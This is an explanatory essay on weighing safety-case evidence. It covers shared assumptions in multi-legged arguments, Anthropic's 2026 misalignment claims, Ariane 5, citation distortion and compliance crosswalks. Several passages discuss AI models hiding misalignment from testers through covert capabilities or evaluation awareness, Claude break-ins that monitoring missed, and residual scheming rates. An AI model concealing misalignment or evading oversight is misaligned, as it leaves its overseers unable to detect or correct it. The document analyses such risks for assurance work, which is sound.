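Doubts combine differently when a developer has several lines of evidence and any one of them would be enough. Engineers call this kind of case a multi-legged argument. Suppose there are two lines of evidence, each with a 10% chance of being unsound. If they are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 10% of 10%, or 1%. This makes the approach attractive, because it seems to produce an excellent argument from mediocre evidence.

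The calculation changes if the legs share an assumption. Suppose the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and both legs fail if it is. Half of each leg's 10% doubt then comes from that assumption. If the assumption is true, each leg still has about a 5.3% chance of failing for its own reasons, and the chance that both fail is less than 0.3%. Adding the 5% from the shared assumption brings the total doubt to about 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent legs. A third leg that relied on the same assumption would reduce the total to 5.01%, and adding more such legs could never reduce it below 5%.

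In 2007, Littlewood and Wright formally analysed multi-legged arguments for a simplified safety system, with one leg based on testing and another on verification (checking the program against its specification). In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third, a useful gain but much less than independent legs would give. They also found cases in which an entirely favourable second leg reduced confidence in the claim. People reason in the same way about results that seem too good. If a weak student gets full marks on a very hard exam, the examiner may begin to doubt the marking, and then the student's other marks as well. Littlewood and Wright took no position on how often this happens when experts judge real systems.

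### Four arguments for "very unlikely"

Anthropic used a multi-legged argument in its August 2026 Risk Report. Claim 3 of the section on misalignment is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains how each word before "misalignment" narrows the claim. *Severe* misalignment could contribute to one of the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers most important. *Pervasive* misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so Anthropic would expect to see it in training or testing. Misalignment is *unknown* when Anthropic has no reason to think it likely exists. Claim 3 therefore excludes the bad behaviour that Anthropic has already seen and misalignment that appears only in rare circumstances, both of which other claims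 address.

Four arguments support the claim, and Anthropic grades each one in words:

| Basis of the argument | How likely the misalignment is, on this basis | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models, trained in similar ways | Unlikely | Anthropic would have noticed it in those models |
| Experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned | Somewhat unlikely | Misalignment that arose by accident would be as easy to see |
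| The particular training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely | Bad behaviour in use would also have appeared in training |
| The alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for bad behaviour | Unlikely | The models did not hide it from the testers |

None of the four arguments supports "very unlikely" by itself. This is not a mistake, because several moderately good reasons can add up to a very good one. Their combined strength depends on what terms like "very unlikely" mean and how much the reasons overlap.

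People mean very different probabilities by words like "unlikely", so some organisations define them numerically. The UN's climate panel, for example, uses "unlikely" for a probability of at most 33% and "very unlikely" for at most 10%. But a 10% chance that a company's best models are severely misaligned would alarm most people, even though it counts as "very unlikely" on that scale.

Suppose, for illustration, that "somewhat unlikely" means 30% and "unlikely" means 15%, so the four arguments give two estimates of 30% and two of 15%. All four are estimates of the same thing, and each already includes an opinion about how likely misalignment was before anyone looked at the evidence. Multiplying them, which gives 0.2%, counts that opinion four times. If the arguments are independent and Anthropic would have put the chance at 50% before considering them, the correct combined figure is about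 0.6%. If it would have started at 30%, the two "somewhat unlikely" arguments have changed nothing, and the combined figure is about 7%. The same four grades can therefore support conclusions more than ten times apart, depending on the starting point.

### What the four arguments share

The arguments are not independent, because they all rely in some way on Anthropic being able to detect severe misalignment (see the last column of the table). Anthropic defends this assumption separately in Claim 1, that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities that would let a model deliberately get around Anthropic's oversight methods. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

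The assumption underneath Claim 3 is therefore graded "unlikely" to be false, while the grade in Claim 3 itself is "very unlikely". These grades can be consistent, because models that could hide misalignment might still not be misaligned, though the four arguments could no longer show whether they were. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities, and that someone who ignored all four arguments would put the chance of severe misalignment at 20%. Even if the arguments were perfect whenever the models could not hide misalignment, a 2% risk would remain. "Very unlikely" might still be a fair description, but that 2% is the product of two judgements that the four arguments do not improve. Better evidence about covert capabilities would reduce it, whereas a fifth argument of the same kind would not.

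Anthropic's earlier claims on this subject were bolder. In April, it concluded that Claude Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", as quoted in a post by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. That conclusion depended on the alignment assessment being reliable enough to detect a misaligned model. Redwood examines that reliability but suggests it isn't yet critical, because models at Mythos's level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even without considering the assessment. That may be right, but then the reassurance comes mostly from this prior judgment about the risk, and a developer should defend that judgment in its safety case as carefully as its tests.

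Mowshowitz accepts Claim 3 but has doubts about the arguments for it. He thinks evaluation awareness could weaken the alignment assessment more than Anthropic acknowledges, especially if a model is dangerous. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour, since it learned of Claude's break-ins only by searching old transcripts after the events at OpenAI.

The missed incidents count against Anthropic's monitoring, but less against Claim 3 than they might seem to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports only four missed incidents among hundreds of millions of transcripts. Monitoring that misses something so rare could still catch misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across a broad range of inputs, provided the model isn't hiding it. The incidents count more against Anthropic's separate claim about misalignment that appears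 only in particular contexts. Anthropic is less confident of that claim, and Mowshowitz finds the arguments for it weak.

Anthropic allowed for doubts about its own reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, its claims implied that the risk from the routes it had examined was "very low", but it rated the risk "low" instead because of increased uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's previous report rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low", and that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for raising the rating.

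Mowshowitz also points out that the total risk could not have been "very low", because Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. An auditor can check this without assigning numbers.

### Should safety cases have probabilities?

Developers could state their confidence in numbers instead of loose words. Barrett and colleagues tried this for an inability argument about cyberattacks in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They observed that a safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, such as that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", which doesn't show the decision-maker how sure anyone is. A probability would show this, and it could also show a developer which doubts matter most and when it has done enough work.

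Rushby (2017), a computer scientist who works on assurance, gave another reason in a talk. The standard for aircraft software sets 71 objectives for programs whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for those at the lowest of the four levels he compared. Doing less for less dangerous software is sensible, but engineers should have some idea of how much confidence they lose by dropping the other 45 objectives.

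Barrett and colleagues used the existing Assurance 2.0 framework, in which the reviewer checks that the argument is logically sound and complete before estimating probabilities. They had difficulty arriving at numbers, but trying to do so helped them improve the safety case. To make the estimates at the ends of the argument's branches easier to reproduce, they used language models as a panel of experts. The models followed the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. Such a panel is cheap to run and leaves a written record. But the models may have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training. Two lines of argument that share an assumption are weaker than two independent ones for the same reason.

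The main criticism of numerical confidence is older than AI safety cases. In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give working engineers trustworthy results. The people who proposed the techniques had rarely tested them in experiments or against past projects, and usually offered one example in which the answer looked reasonable. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals, altered the examples, and showed that the techniques could also give implausible answers.

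Averaging a reviewer's confidence across all of a system's hazards can hide the kind of gap that a safety case is supposed to expose. If the reviewer is 99% confident that nine hazards are under control, and the tenth scores zero because nobody has looked at it, the average is still 89%. On the Nimrod, the hazard that nobody had properly assessed was a fire that could destroy the aircraft. The average also looks more objective than the judgements that went into it.

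Graydon and Holloway wanted techniques for quantifying confidence to be validated further before anyone relied on them to decide whether to put a critical system into use. That condition is reasonable but hard to meet, because someone would have to compare many confidence figures with how often the systems later failed, and there will never be enough catastrophic failures to make that comparison for catastrophes.

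The criticism applies less to simple arithmetic with stated assumptions. The invented percentages for Claim 3 can't be used to estimate how likely Mythos 5 is to be misaligned, but they show that better evidence about covert capabilities would help more than a fifth argument. Supporters of numerical confidence have since proposed a method that uses only simple rules like these, including adding doubts together as a worst case, and they argue that it avoids the implausible answers Graydon and Holloway found. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of five premises, the method guarantees only 50% confidence that all five are true, and a developer who wants to report a higher figure has to show how the doubts are related.

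## When does an earlier result fail to support a new claim?

Even a carefully calculated failure rate describes only one system used in one way. Retesting is slow and expensive, so developers often rely on earlier results about another model, task or industry. This is often reasonable, but it is a mistake when the earlier result, though sound, doesn't support the new claim. The hospital's supplier made this mistake when it used the old version's 300 answers as evidence about a version that could search the web.

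Reviewers can easily miss the fault because the cited test is real and had the reported outcome. The weak point is the assumption, which authors seldom state, that the earlier case resembles the new one in every way that matters.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine began to ignite, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

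The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. It calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it to a format that can hold numbers only up to 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number was too large. The software treated this as a fault and shut down the unit's processor, as its specification required. A backup unit running identical software had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then processed diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

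Engineers had considered this type of error years before. They identified seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that later failed, to limit the computer's workload and because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right about Ariane 4, where the variable that later failed could not reach its limit while that part of the software was running, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster.

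*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) generously credits the software with all 116 Ariane 4 missions, including those flown after the accident. Even a thousand successful missions would not have revealed the problem, because the variable would have stayed within its limit on every one.

The software did not need to make this calculation in flight. The calculation was part of a procedure that aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let launch crews restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in its last few seconds, and they had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The board presumed that engineers had kept the function that destroyed the rocket because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well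 on Ariane 4.

The project had two good chances to find the fault. The first was in testing the unit itself, but the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier did not test against it. The second was in simulations of the whole flight. Engineers had planned to include the real unit in these, but in 1992 they decided to simulate it instead, partly because they considered it already fully qualified. The board accepted their technical reasons but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. When investigators later ran the software with the real trajectory, it failed in the same way.

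### When is a component "proven in use"?

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has rules for this kind of reuse. It sometimes accepts a component that its makers did not develop to the standard, if the component's record shows it is "proven in use". According to an official explanation reproduced in Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, the previous conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If the conditions differ in any way, analysis and testing must show that hidden design faults are unlikely enough.

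The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence a user needs to argue that a component is proven in use, including its hours in use, a record of changes to its built-in software, and proof that the new application is "clearly comparable". The user must also have a formal system for recording failures that distinguishes dangerous failures from safe ones. For reused software, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) allows this argument only at the lower two of the standard's four safety integrity levels, which set how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously.

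The record also has to be long. The lowest level allows about one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and Schäbe and Braband say a component needs at least 300,000 hours without one to qualify. They add that engineers who fix a bug should usually treat the fixed version as a different component.

Ladkin (2013) argues in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* that the 2010 edition of the standard sets too loose a condition by accepting "sufficiently similar" use. He imagines a temperature sensor whose software has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The manufacturer has to fit new supporting chips, then sells the sensor to a plant where extreme conditions occur for a few hours every day. The sensor had previously been exposed to such conditions only in emergencies, after which the plant shut down and the software restarted. In the new plant, the chips report errors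 more often and the software keeps running, so its error log overflows and the sensor fails about once every two weeks.

Every condition in the new plant was within the sensor's specification, but extreme conditions were much more frequent than before. Ladkin would therefore require the software's inputs to occur with the same frequencies in the new use as in the old. He would also require perfect detection of failures, because a record showing no failures is weak evidence if the component that fails is also the one that records failures.

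Conditions can change even if nobody replaces or moves anything. Schäbe and Braband discuss the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One fault appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. The machine's early record was probably good partly because its operators were still slow. People who misuse AI models also improve with practice, so a few months without incidents after a release are weaker evidence about the following year than they seem.

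### From one model or task to another

Few language models could qualify as proven in use. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that the software must stay exactly the same throughout a long record of use, for example a year or more, so developers can't improve a model by retraining it during that time. By the time a language model had such a record, its developer would probably have replaced it.

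An AI system may change while keeping the same name. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) lists the parts of an AI service that can change its behaviour, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its standing instructions, the documents it can retrieve and the filters around it. Zhao cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently. A safety case that cites a test of "ChatGPT" therefore needs to state which version was tested and why the result still applies.

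Results from earlier models should still carry some weight, because models that a company trains in similar ways probably have a lot in common. Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models as one of the four arguments for Claim 3. But an inability argument depends on what a model can't do, and developers usually release a new model because it can do more. The new model therefore tends to differ from the old one in the capabilities the argument depends on, much as Ariane 5 differed from Ariane 4 in speed. Earlier results are probably better evidence about properties that the developer has not tried to change.

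Results may not carry over between tasks either, even when the tasks have the same name. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one test of reading comprehension and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was 80% like the first test and 20% like the second could expect about 84% correct answers, or 62% if the proportions were reversed. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao also cites, found that changing the format of questions without changing their meaning could shift the accuracy of one Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points. If results can differ this much between two reading tests, a developer has to justify any inference between whole fields, as Anthropic needed to when it used AI research as a proxy for all research.

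### "Less capable" and "safe"

A comparison between two models can be accurate without showing that either is safe. Anthropic's repeated observation that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4 did not show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous.

Comparing a model with a stronger one can support a claim of safety if the developer has already shown that the stronger model lacks the dangerous skill. Anthropic's February 2026 report reasonably extended its conclusion about Opus 4.6 to less capable models, even if the argument about Opus 4.6 itself was flawed. The less capable model also has to be weaker at that particular skill, because a model with a lower average score might still be better at biology.

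OpenAI and Apollo Research's results are good evidence that deliberative alignment reduced scheming in their tests, but they don't show that the remaining rate, under 1%, is acceptable. That also depends on how often people use the model and how much harm each case could do.

Zhao recommends that developers supplement comparative scores with claims about a specified version, group of users and kind of failure. His example is an AI system that handles billing disputes. The company would accept it only if, at 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of conversations ended in a serious failure. The decision would apply for a stated period and allow only limited changes to the system, so a reader could tell when the claim had expired. By the last section's formula, 119 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough, if they were representative and correctly graded. This would be a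 modest claim, and Zhao warns that reliability claims do not replace separate arguments about safety and security.

### When precedent is good evidence

The Ariane 5 project also relied on some earlier results that still applied. The supplier had tested the inertial reference system under harsher environmental conditions than engineers expected on Ariane 5. There was a physical reason to expect those results to hold, since a unit that survives strong vibration, for example, will normally survive weaker vibration. The tests were good evidence that the unit would withstand the flight, but they were irrelevant to whether its software could handle the trajectory.

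An earlier result is good evidence for a new claim if it concerns the same property, the systems and conditions are similar, and there is reason to expect the result to carry over. If the hospital's supplier changes only the colours on the assistant's screen, the 300 answers remain good evidence, because the colours can't affect what the model writes. If a second hospital with similar patients installs the same version, the answers are still fairly good evidence. A children's hospital would need new tests, because its staff would ask about doses that the old questions rarely covered.

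The last condition, a reason to expect the result to carry over, matters most when the systems differ in many ways, as any two language models do. No one can check every difference, but a developer can say which ones could affect the result and test those, as the Ariane engineers could have done with the trajectory.

### Do safety cases suit AI because other industries use them?

The case for using safety cases in AI is itself partly an argument from precedent. Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning they find in the papers by Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues:

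1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries provide useful techniques that developers can apply to frontier AI.
3. Therefore, developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.

The nuclear industry's record with safety cases supports the conclusion about AI only if developers bring over some of the relevant techniques. A company that borrows only the name "safety case" cannot appeal to that record.

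That is right, but the argument has a problem before the condition. Feakins and colleagues introduce it by saying that both papers rely on other industries having used safety cases "successfully". But its first line and the passages they quote from the two papers mention only that safety cases were used, and nobody has measured well how successful they were.

The condition is also too easy to meet, since Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that every AI paper they surveyed draws on older safety methods or literature in some form. The success of safety cases would carry over to AI only if developers adopted the practices that produced it, and nobody knows which those are. If safety cases help mainly because engineers learn about their own system by writing the argument, an AI company could get the same benefit from an informal document written by its own staff. If the benefit comes from changing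 the design early, even a well-constructed argument about a finished model would provide little of it.

Some practices may not work for AI even if developers adopt them faithfully. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a system against its specification, to struggle with large general-purpose neural networks. They also note that engineers in other fields can derive safety requirements from established standards, which frontier AI mostly lacks. Feakins and colleagues are more optimistic about hazard logs.

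Feakins and colleagues also see a possible parallel between safety integrity levels and the levels in AI companies' safety frameworks. The resemblance is fairly loose, because a safety integrity level sets a target failure rate for a function, whereas the AI levels describe capabilities that call for safeguards. They suggest developing industry standards to support the AI levels, which would make the comparison more useful.

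The paper's own recommendations also rely on precedent. It presents its example argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety cases, and cites 2014 evidence that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation. That shows the notation was widely used, but not that the safety cases were sound. Haddon-Cave had found serious faults in military safety cases only five years earlier.

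Safety cases may still be suitable for AI, and a better argument for them does not depend on other industries. When Anthropic wrote down its premise that a model unable to fully automate research posed little risk, METR could see and question it. A developer can test directly whether writing out arguments exposes weak premises in its own work.

### How often do citations fail to support the claim?

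Precedents often reach a safety case through a chain of citations, and a claim can change along the way. Feakins and colleagues describe how Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested that reviewers consider "risk cases" alongside safety cases. The International AI Safety Report then cited the suggestion. But Haddon-Cave had proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence had rejected the proposal. A reader of the report could easily mistake the idea for established practice.

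In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the belief that in people with inclusion body myositis, beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in muscle and damages it. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they gave for their statements about it.

Ten of the papers contained the most relevant experimental data. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten. Reviews and other papers without their own data then cited one another, so the belief seemed to have much more support than the experiments provided.

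Twenty-seven papers said that the protein appeared before other signs of the disease, either as a hypothesis or as a fact, and gave 37 citations for it. Nine of those citations were to papers that did not address the order of events, so they did not support the statement at all. In another case, the original paper said that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", but a later paper cited it when stating as fact that they came first.

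Greenberg studied a single belief, so his percentages don't estimate how often this happens in general. They also don't show that the belief was false. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar citation network among studies of surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs, in which an article that questioned the operation's effectiveness received only two citations.

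In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that checked citations against their sources. The studies covered about 32,000 quotations, which here include any statement an author attributes to a source. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. In one serious error, a claim about memory in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome cited sources that never mentioned the condition. In a minor one, a paper reported "42 patients" where the source had "42 abscesses in 40 patients".

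The new estimate is lower than the one in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) because the method changed. The 2015 paper put the error rate at 25.4%, with 11.9% serious. Some of the underlying studies reported only how many references they had checked, and papers often cite the same reference more than once, so dividing the errors by the number of references makes the rate too high. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this in the studies from their first review, the older estimate fell to 17.0%. They found no sign that accuracy had improved since the 1980s.

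*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* recalculated the citation error rate in medicine as 14.5%. *MyCites* reports that Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations in ecology and found that 7.2% did not support the claim at all, which is close to the rate of serious errors in medicine.

These figures come from journal articles in medicine and ecology, not AI safety cases, so quoting 16.9% as the error rate for risk reports would again apply a result from one field to another without support. Even within medicine, Baethge and Jergas's results imply that a new study could plausibly find a rate between 5% and 46%.

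Checking quotations would also find only some of a safety case's faults. It could have shown that Anthropic's account of its staff survey left out the word "modest", but not that the survey is weak support for a claim of "very low" risk.

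## When is a mapping between standards mistaken for proof of compliance?

A developer can also cite its compliance with one standard as evidence that it meets another or obeys a law. It will often rely on a crosswalk, a table that maps the requirements of one standard or law to those of another. AI companies have good reason to want such tables, because three documents with different origins address many of the same topics.

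ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The EU AI Act is a binding law, and its most demanding requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. All three set expectations for risk management, documentation and human oversight, so a company that has done the work for one wants to reuse it for the others.

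To make a crosswalk, someone splits each document into separate requirements, compares them in pairs and records which are related. An entry in the resulting table shows only that two requirements are related. Crosswalk inflation, a convenient label rather than an established term, means treating such an entry as proof that an organisation meets a requirement.

### What an entry lets a reader infer

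*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) observes that many mappings don't explain how two items are related. One item might be equivalent to the other, a prerequisite for it, or merely on an overlapping subject. A mapping without this explanation can point people to useful passages, but they still have to read both documents. The guide deals mainly with cybersecurity and privacy, but its method works for other subjects.

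The guide also describes a more informative kind of mapping, which uses five relations from set theory. Suppose an organisation has shown that it meets requirement A, and wants to know about requirement B:

| Entry | Meaning | What follows for B |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | They ask for the same thing | The organisation meets B |
| A is a superset of B | A asks for everything in B and more | The organisation meets B |
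| A is a subset of B | B asks for everything in A and more | It meets part of B and needs evidence for the rest |
| A intersects with B | They overlap, but each asks for something the other does not | It meets part of B, but the entry doesn't say which part |
| No relationship | They share nothing | Nothing |

These inferences hold only if the entry is correct and both requirements apply to the same organisation or system. The organisation also has to show separately that it meets A, because a crosswalk compares texts and doesn't record what anyone has done.

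The relation also depends on what the mapper compared. Two NIST frameworks contain almost the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". Scarfone and colleagues explain that the sentences intersect if the mapper compares wording, but are equal if the mapper compares meaning and the two words mean the same thing in context. They therefore require each entry to state whether it compares wording, meaning or the results of carrying out the requirement.

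Anyone can reduce a detailed mapping to a plain list of pairs by deleting a column, but an expert would have to re-examine each pair to restore the lost detail.

### One lender, two rules about data

Suppose a lender certified to ISO/IEC 42001 builds a credit-scoring system. The lender's crosswalk links the standard's controls A.7.1 to A.7.3, on managing data, to Article 10 of the AI Act, on data governance. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), a framework for AI in transport systems, compares the same provisions and describes the ISO controls as requiring data management without prescribing its content. Article 10 is much more detailed and requires the provider, among other things, to make sure that the data is relevant and representative, examine it for bias and identify gaps.

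Some of the lender's existing evidence carries over to Article 10:

| Evidence from the ISO/IEC 42001 audit | Value under Article 10 |
|---|---|
| A company-wide procedure for managing data | Shows how staff should have handled this system's data, not how they did |
| Audit records showing that sampled teams followed the procedure | Useful only if the sample included the credit-scoring team |
| A record of where this system's training data came from | Carries over directly |
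| The certificate | Does not show that this system's data meets Article 10 |

The lender may still have no evidence that its data represents the people who will apply for loans, or that anyone has examined the data for bias. It needs evidence of both, even if its auditor was right to issue the certificate.

Butt and colleagues conclude that any implementation satisfying Article 10 also satisfies the ISO controls, which would make Article 10 the superset. That is plausible if both rules apply to the same data, but Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, points out that the standard governs an organisation's management system, whereas the Act governs particular AI systems and the companies responsible for them. The lender could satisfy Article 10 for its credit scorer by preparing that system's data properly, yet fail the ISO controls because it has no procedure for its other AI systems.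 "Intersects with" is therefore a safer entry in the mapping than "superset".

The word "subset" can mislead. In NIST's terms, the stricter rule is the superset because it asks for more. Butt and colleagues describe the stricter rule as having a smaller set of acceptable implementations, which makes it the subset. Anyone who combined the two kinds of table without noticing this difference would mistake which rule is stricter.

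Dhiman identifies two more differences that a table of matching clauses can hide: the Act is binding while the standard is voluntary, and they differ on what counts as risk. The lender might assess its credit scorer and find little risk, but the system would still be high-risk in law because credit scoring is on the Act's list. A row linking "risk assessment" in one document to "risk" in the other would not show this conflict.

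### Why chains of mappings fail

A company may have a crosswalk from standard A to standard B and another from B to C, and want to skip the work of comparing A with C. Suppose the three requirements are:

- A: train staff to handle data, and test them every year.
- B: train staff to handle data, and log every access to it.
- C: log every access to data, and keep the logs for six months.

Standard A overlaps with standard B because both require training, and B overlaps with standard C because both require logs. But A and C share no requirements, so a company could fully meet A without keeping any logs.

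Some chains of mappings are valid. If A is a superset of B, and B is a superset of C, then A is a superset of C, provided whoever made the mappings compared the same thing each time. Scarfone and colleagues warn readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, because different people may have made the two mappings for different purposes.

The same fault can occur when a company maps every standard to one central list of its own controls. Two requirements can both fall under a broad control called "documentation" and have nothing else in common. Butt and colleagues reduce 154 obligations from the three AI documents to 12 such controls, an average of nearly 13 each. Their documentation control combines an ISO clause that requires "documented information" in general terms with an annex of the AI Act that specifies what the documents must contain. They link each control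 to the original clauses and tell users to treat the Act's annex as the minimum. Users can avoid the mistake only if they follow those links rather than relying on the 12 controls alone.

### From a shared topic to a coverage percentage

A row in a crosswalk can become a false claim of compliance in three steps. The first is to treat two requirements on the same topic as equivalent. The Art of Service's *What We Found Re-Judging 23,000 Control Mappings* gives an example from C5, a German standard for cloud services. The C5 criterion titled "Access to cloud customer data" requires the provider to tell customers within 72 hours when someone has accessed their data. The company, which sells crosswalks, had mapped rules from eight other frameworks to this criterion, but those rules are about restricting access.

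The next mistake is to treat a written control as a working one. The Art of Service found that its mappings often matched a requirement to issue a policy with a requirement to do what the policy describes. A company can publish a policy nobody follows, or follow a practice it never wrote down, so evidence of a policy doesn't establish the practice, or vice versa. This mistake accounted for 23% of the corrections in one framework.

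The last step is to count the mapped rows and report the total as a percentage. Butt and colleagues tested their 12 controls with software that calculates how much of each document the controls cover. For an invented city intersection with 12 AI components, it reported average coverage of 91.7%. The software was given only each component's name, location, risk level and owner, so it had no information about whether anyone had carried out a control. It reported 88.1% for an invented rural intersection with two components.

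The percentage also depends on what the mapper leaves out. For the AI Act, the city intersection scored 91.9%, or 34 of 37 obligations. Butt and colleagues had excluded eight of about 45 obligations, which concerned regulators, conformity assessment bodies and product marking, because engineers could not turn them into technical controls. This was sensible for their purpose, but if they had counted all 45, the same 34 obligations would have scored about 76%. The score also weights binding legal duties and voluntary suggestions equally.

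The paper states clearly that these figures measure coverage of its list, not compliance. A company would overstate this result if it quoted "91.7% coverage" to a customer or regulator as though the figure described the company's own conduct.

A single percentage also hides the direction of the mapping. The Art of Service compared the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, with SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls. Evidence of meeting the GDPR covered 4.3% of the NIST catalogue, while evidence of meeting the catalogue covered 35% of the GDPR. A company that knows only that the two documents are "35% aligned" can't tell which one's evidence covers 35% of the other.

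### How often are the mappings themselves wrong?

Dhiman argues that differences in legal status, subject and idea of risk determine when a mapping "silently fails". The argument is persuasive, and the lender's data shows how such a failure could happen. But the paper compares documents and does not measure how often mappings fail in practice.

Butt and colleagues used software to check every link in their mapping between the 154 obligations, the 12 controls and 20 supporting documents, and found none broken. Yet they write that the annex of controls in ISO/IEC 42001 has nine areas, while their catalogue cites 12 areas, numbered as high as A.18. References to at least three of those areas must therefore be wrong. The software could not detect these errors because it checked the links against the catalogue and not against the standard.

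No independent expert has yet assessed the mapping. Butt and colleagues plan to have two practitioners separately classify 30 of the obligations, and to measure how often the two agree. The researchers also report that merging the 12 controls into eight would not have changed their main results, so those results can't show that they grouped the obligations correctly.

The only large error count comes from The Art of Service, which sells crosswalks between standards and has an interest in the result. The company withdrew 72 crosswalks from sale because they relied entirely on mappings from one automated process. It then reassessed all 23,003 mappings, asking whether an assessor would accept the evidence for one requirement as satisfying the other, and tried to refute each mapping that passed. It rejected 12,944 (56%), including some that had counted towards coverage customers had paid for.

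The company's admission that it sold bad mappings is more credible than a boast. But it has replaced the process that produced them with a stricter one whose results it now sells, and a high error rate for the old process helps sell those results. The company does not say whether people or software judged the mappings, and nobody outside it appears to have checked the rejections. Its test was also demanding, so many of the rejected pairs may be related and would have been correct entries in a crosswalk meant only to show that relationship.

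The 56% is therefore an estimate of how often one discontinued process failed one company's test, not an error rate for crosswalks in general, let alone for crosswalks between AI standards. The company's newer review, for example, removed about 24% of 65,733 candidate mappings. The Art of Service overstates its evidence when it says that the same fault affects "every control mapping you have been sent in a spreadsheet". Its data does show that thousands of wrong entries can reach paying customers unnoticed.

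### Does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate count under the AI Act?

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only after the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, most of whom work at the Commission's research centre, also emphasise this condition.

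ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. The European standards bodies instead wrote a new standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard supporting the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

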